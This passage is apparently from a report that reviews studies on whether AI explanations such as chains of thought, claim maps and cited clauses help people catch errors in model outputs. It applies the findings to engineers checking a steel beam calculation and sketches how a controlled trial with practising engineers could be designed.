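Readers are poor judges of which format helps them catch errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people solutions of about four steps in six formats. Some solutions contained a single planted error. With plain step-by-step text, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct solutions. For the most popular format, which states a plan and then carries it out, the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Each person judged each format only once and saw the same problem in all six, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

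Full chains of thought are much longer. People interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found them repetitive and badly organised, and lost track of which premises led to which conclusions when the model corrected itself. Several relied on web searches or their own knowledge instead.

Diagrams made people better at judging an AI's answers on some problems but worse on others. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared text explanations with a map of the model's claims, with lines showing support and objection, in a study of 204 people. On hard verbal puzzles, the map reduced over-trust and helped participants correct the AI's errors, but they found it tiring and less satisfying than text. On visual puzzles, they preferred the map but were worse at judging the AI's answers with it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that linked claims to evidence lowered people's stated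 trust in the model without significantly changing how much they relied on it. An office should therefore not choose a format by asking its engineers which one they like.

### The cost of checking

Many of these results make sense if, as Fok and Weld (2023) proposed in *In Search of Verifiability*, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2022) adds that people weigh the effort of checking. In its experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard to do unaided. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand and fell when a correct answer earned a bonus.

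A rough formula shows how the same explanation can help or mislead. Let e be the chance that a draft is wrong, d the share of errors that a check would find, and M the cost of missing one, in minutes of later work. A check that takes v minutes is worth doing if

e × d × M > v

Take e = 5%, d = 0.8 and M = 600, all invented. The check is then worth up to 24 minutes. A good explanation lowers v or raises d. A fluent one that is hard to check does neither, but it can lower the reader's estimate of e. If the engineer comes away thinking that the chance of an error is 1%, the check seems worth only about 5 minutes, and a 10-minute check doesn't get done. (Where a mistake could injure someone, M is far larger and the check is always worth doing.)

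The exam study fits this account in one respect. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 59% when they also saw the chain of thought. Those who said they knew the answer judged 80% correctly with the answer alone and 64% with the chain of thought, though that group was probably small. People who can check an answer themselves may gain little from reading the model's reasons.

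### Four explanations of one beam

The engineer with the IPE 330 could receive any of four kinds of explanation. The times below are rough.

| Explanation | What the checker does with it | Time | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written rationale: "deflection governs, and an IPE 330 is stiff enough" | Redoes the calculation | As long as starting again | Anything, if the checker only reads it |
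| A cited clause for the span/360 limit | Looks it up and reads the conditions around it | A few minutes | A real clause that doesn't apply to this beam |
| The deflection formula with its inputs | Recomputes 13.7 mm and compares it with 16.7 mm | A minute or two | A wrong load or an unrestrained flange |
| A feature diagram of how the model chose "330" | Interprets the diagram, then tests it on the model | An hour or two for one token | Anything, because it describes the model and not the beam |

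The rationale would read just as well at a load of 40 kN/m, but recomputing the formula would show that the beam fails. The feature diagram fails the test as a way to catch a bad beam, because reading it takes far longer than checking the beam. It might help people predict what the model will do on the next job. None of these experiments tested such a diagram. The closest thing was Wang and colleagues' maps, which contained readable claims instead of features with guessed labels.

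None of the four deals well with the top flange, but Kaufman and Murali's follow-up interviews suggest an approach that might. Programmers generally did better on assertions they could compare with the specification clause by clause, and they were wrong in 7 of the 12 cases where they went by intuition. A model could list its assumptions about supports, restraint, loads and limits in the order of the brief, one per line. An engineer can compare "Top flange held by the floor slab" with a drawing in seconds. A missing line is also easier to notice in a list with fixed entries, although nobody has tested this on structural calculations.

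Checkers may also need prompting to look at the result itself. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 professional data analysts, who began by asking what the AI had done. They considered whether the result made sense only after something looked wrong. An engineer who works that way could follow a tidy procedure that selects an IPE 220 beam without noticing that the beam looks thin for a 6 m span.

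### What a trial with engineers would have to measure

About four in five of the roughly 1,200 participants in the eight main experiments above were students, recent school leavers or people recruited online, and they answered trivia, exam questions or puzzles. The programmers and doctors also worked on short, self-contained problems, and no participant had a project to deliver or a professional licence at stake.

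This could make the results too pessimistic for engineering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias (over-reliance on automated advice) appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the evidence was much weaker in the three other studies that did so. The results could also be too optimistic, because participants who know that half the answers are wrong stay alert, while an engineer whose assistant has been right for months may not.

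There is almost no direct evidence from engineers. *DUCTILE* (2026), which describes an agent for engineering analysis, reports a trial with two engineers and calls for a controlled study of accuracy, completion time and confidence. Such a study would have to report accuracy as two separate figures, how often engineers accept correct drafts and how often they accept wrong ones. Confidence would be useful only for checking whether it tracks those figures.

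Such a trial should give practising engineers whole briefs with drawings, and plant errors that matter in practice: an arithmetic slip, a clause that doesn't apply, a free flange treated as restrained, a missing load case. Every group should see the same drafts with different explanations, to avoid the problem in the radiology experiment. One group should get no explanation, and another should estimate a size before seeing the model's. Engineers should also have to say where the error is, because they can't correct it without locating it. To test whether an explanation helps engineers predict the model, the researchers could ask them what it will choose at 40 kN/m.

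The trial would need about 170 reviews of wrong drafts for each type of explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of wrong drafts that engineers accept. It would need more if each engineer reviews several drafts. If one draft in ten is wrong, that means about 1,700 reviews per type, or nearly 570 hours of engineers' time at 20 minutes per review. Planting more errors would reduce the number of reviews needed, but it would also make the engineers more suspicious than they are at work.
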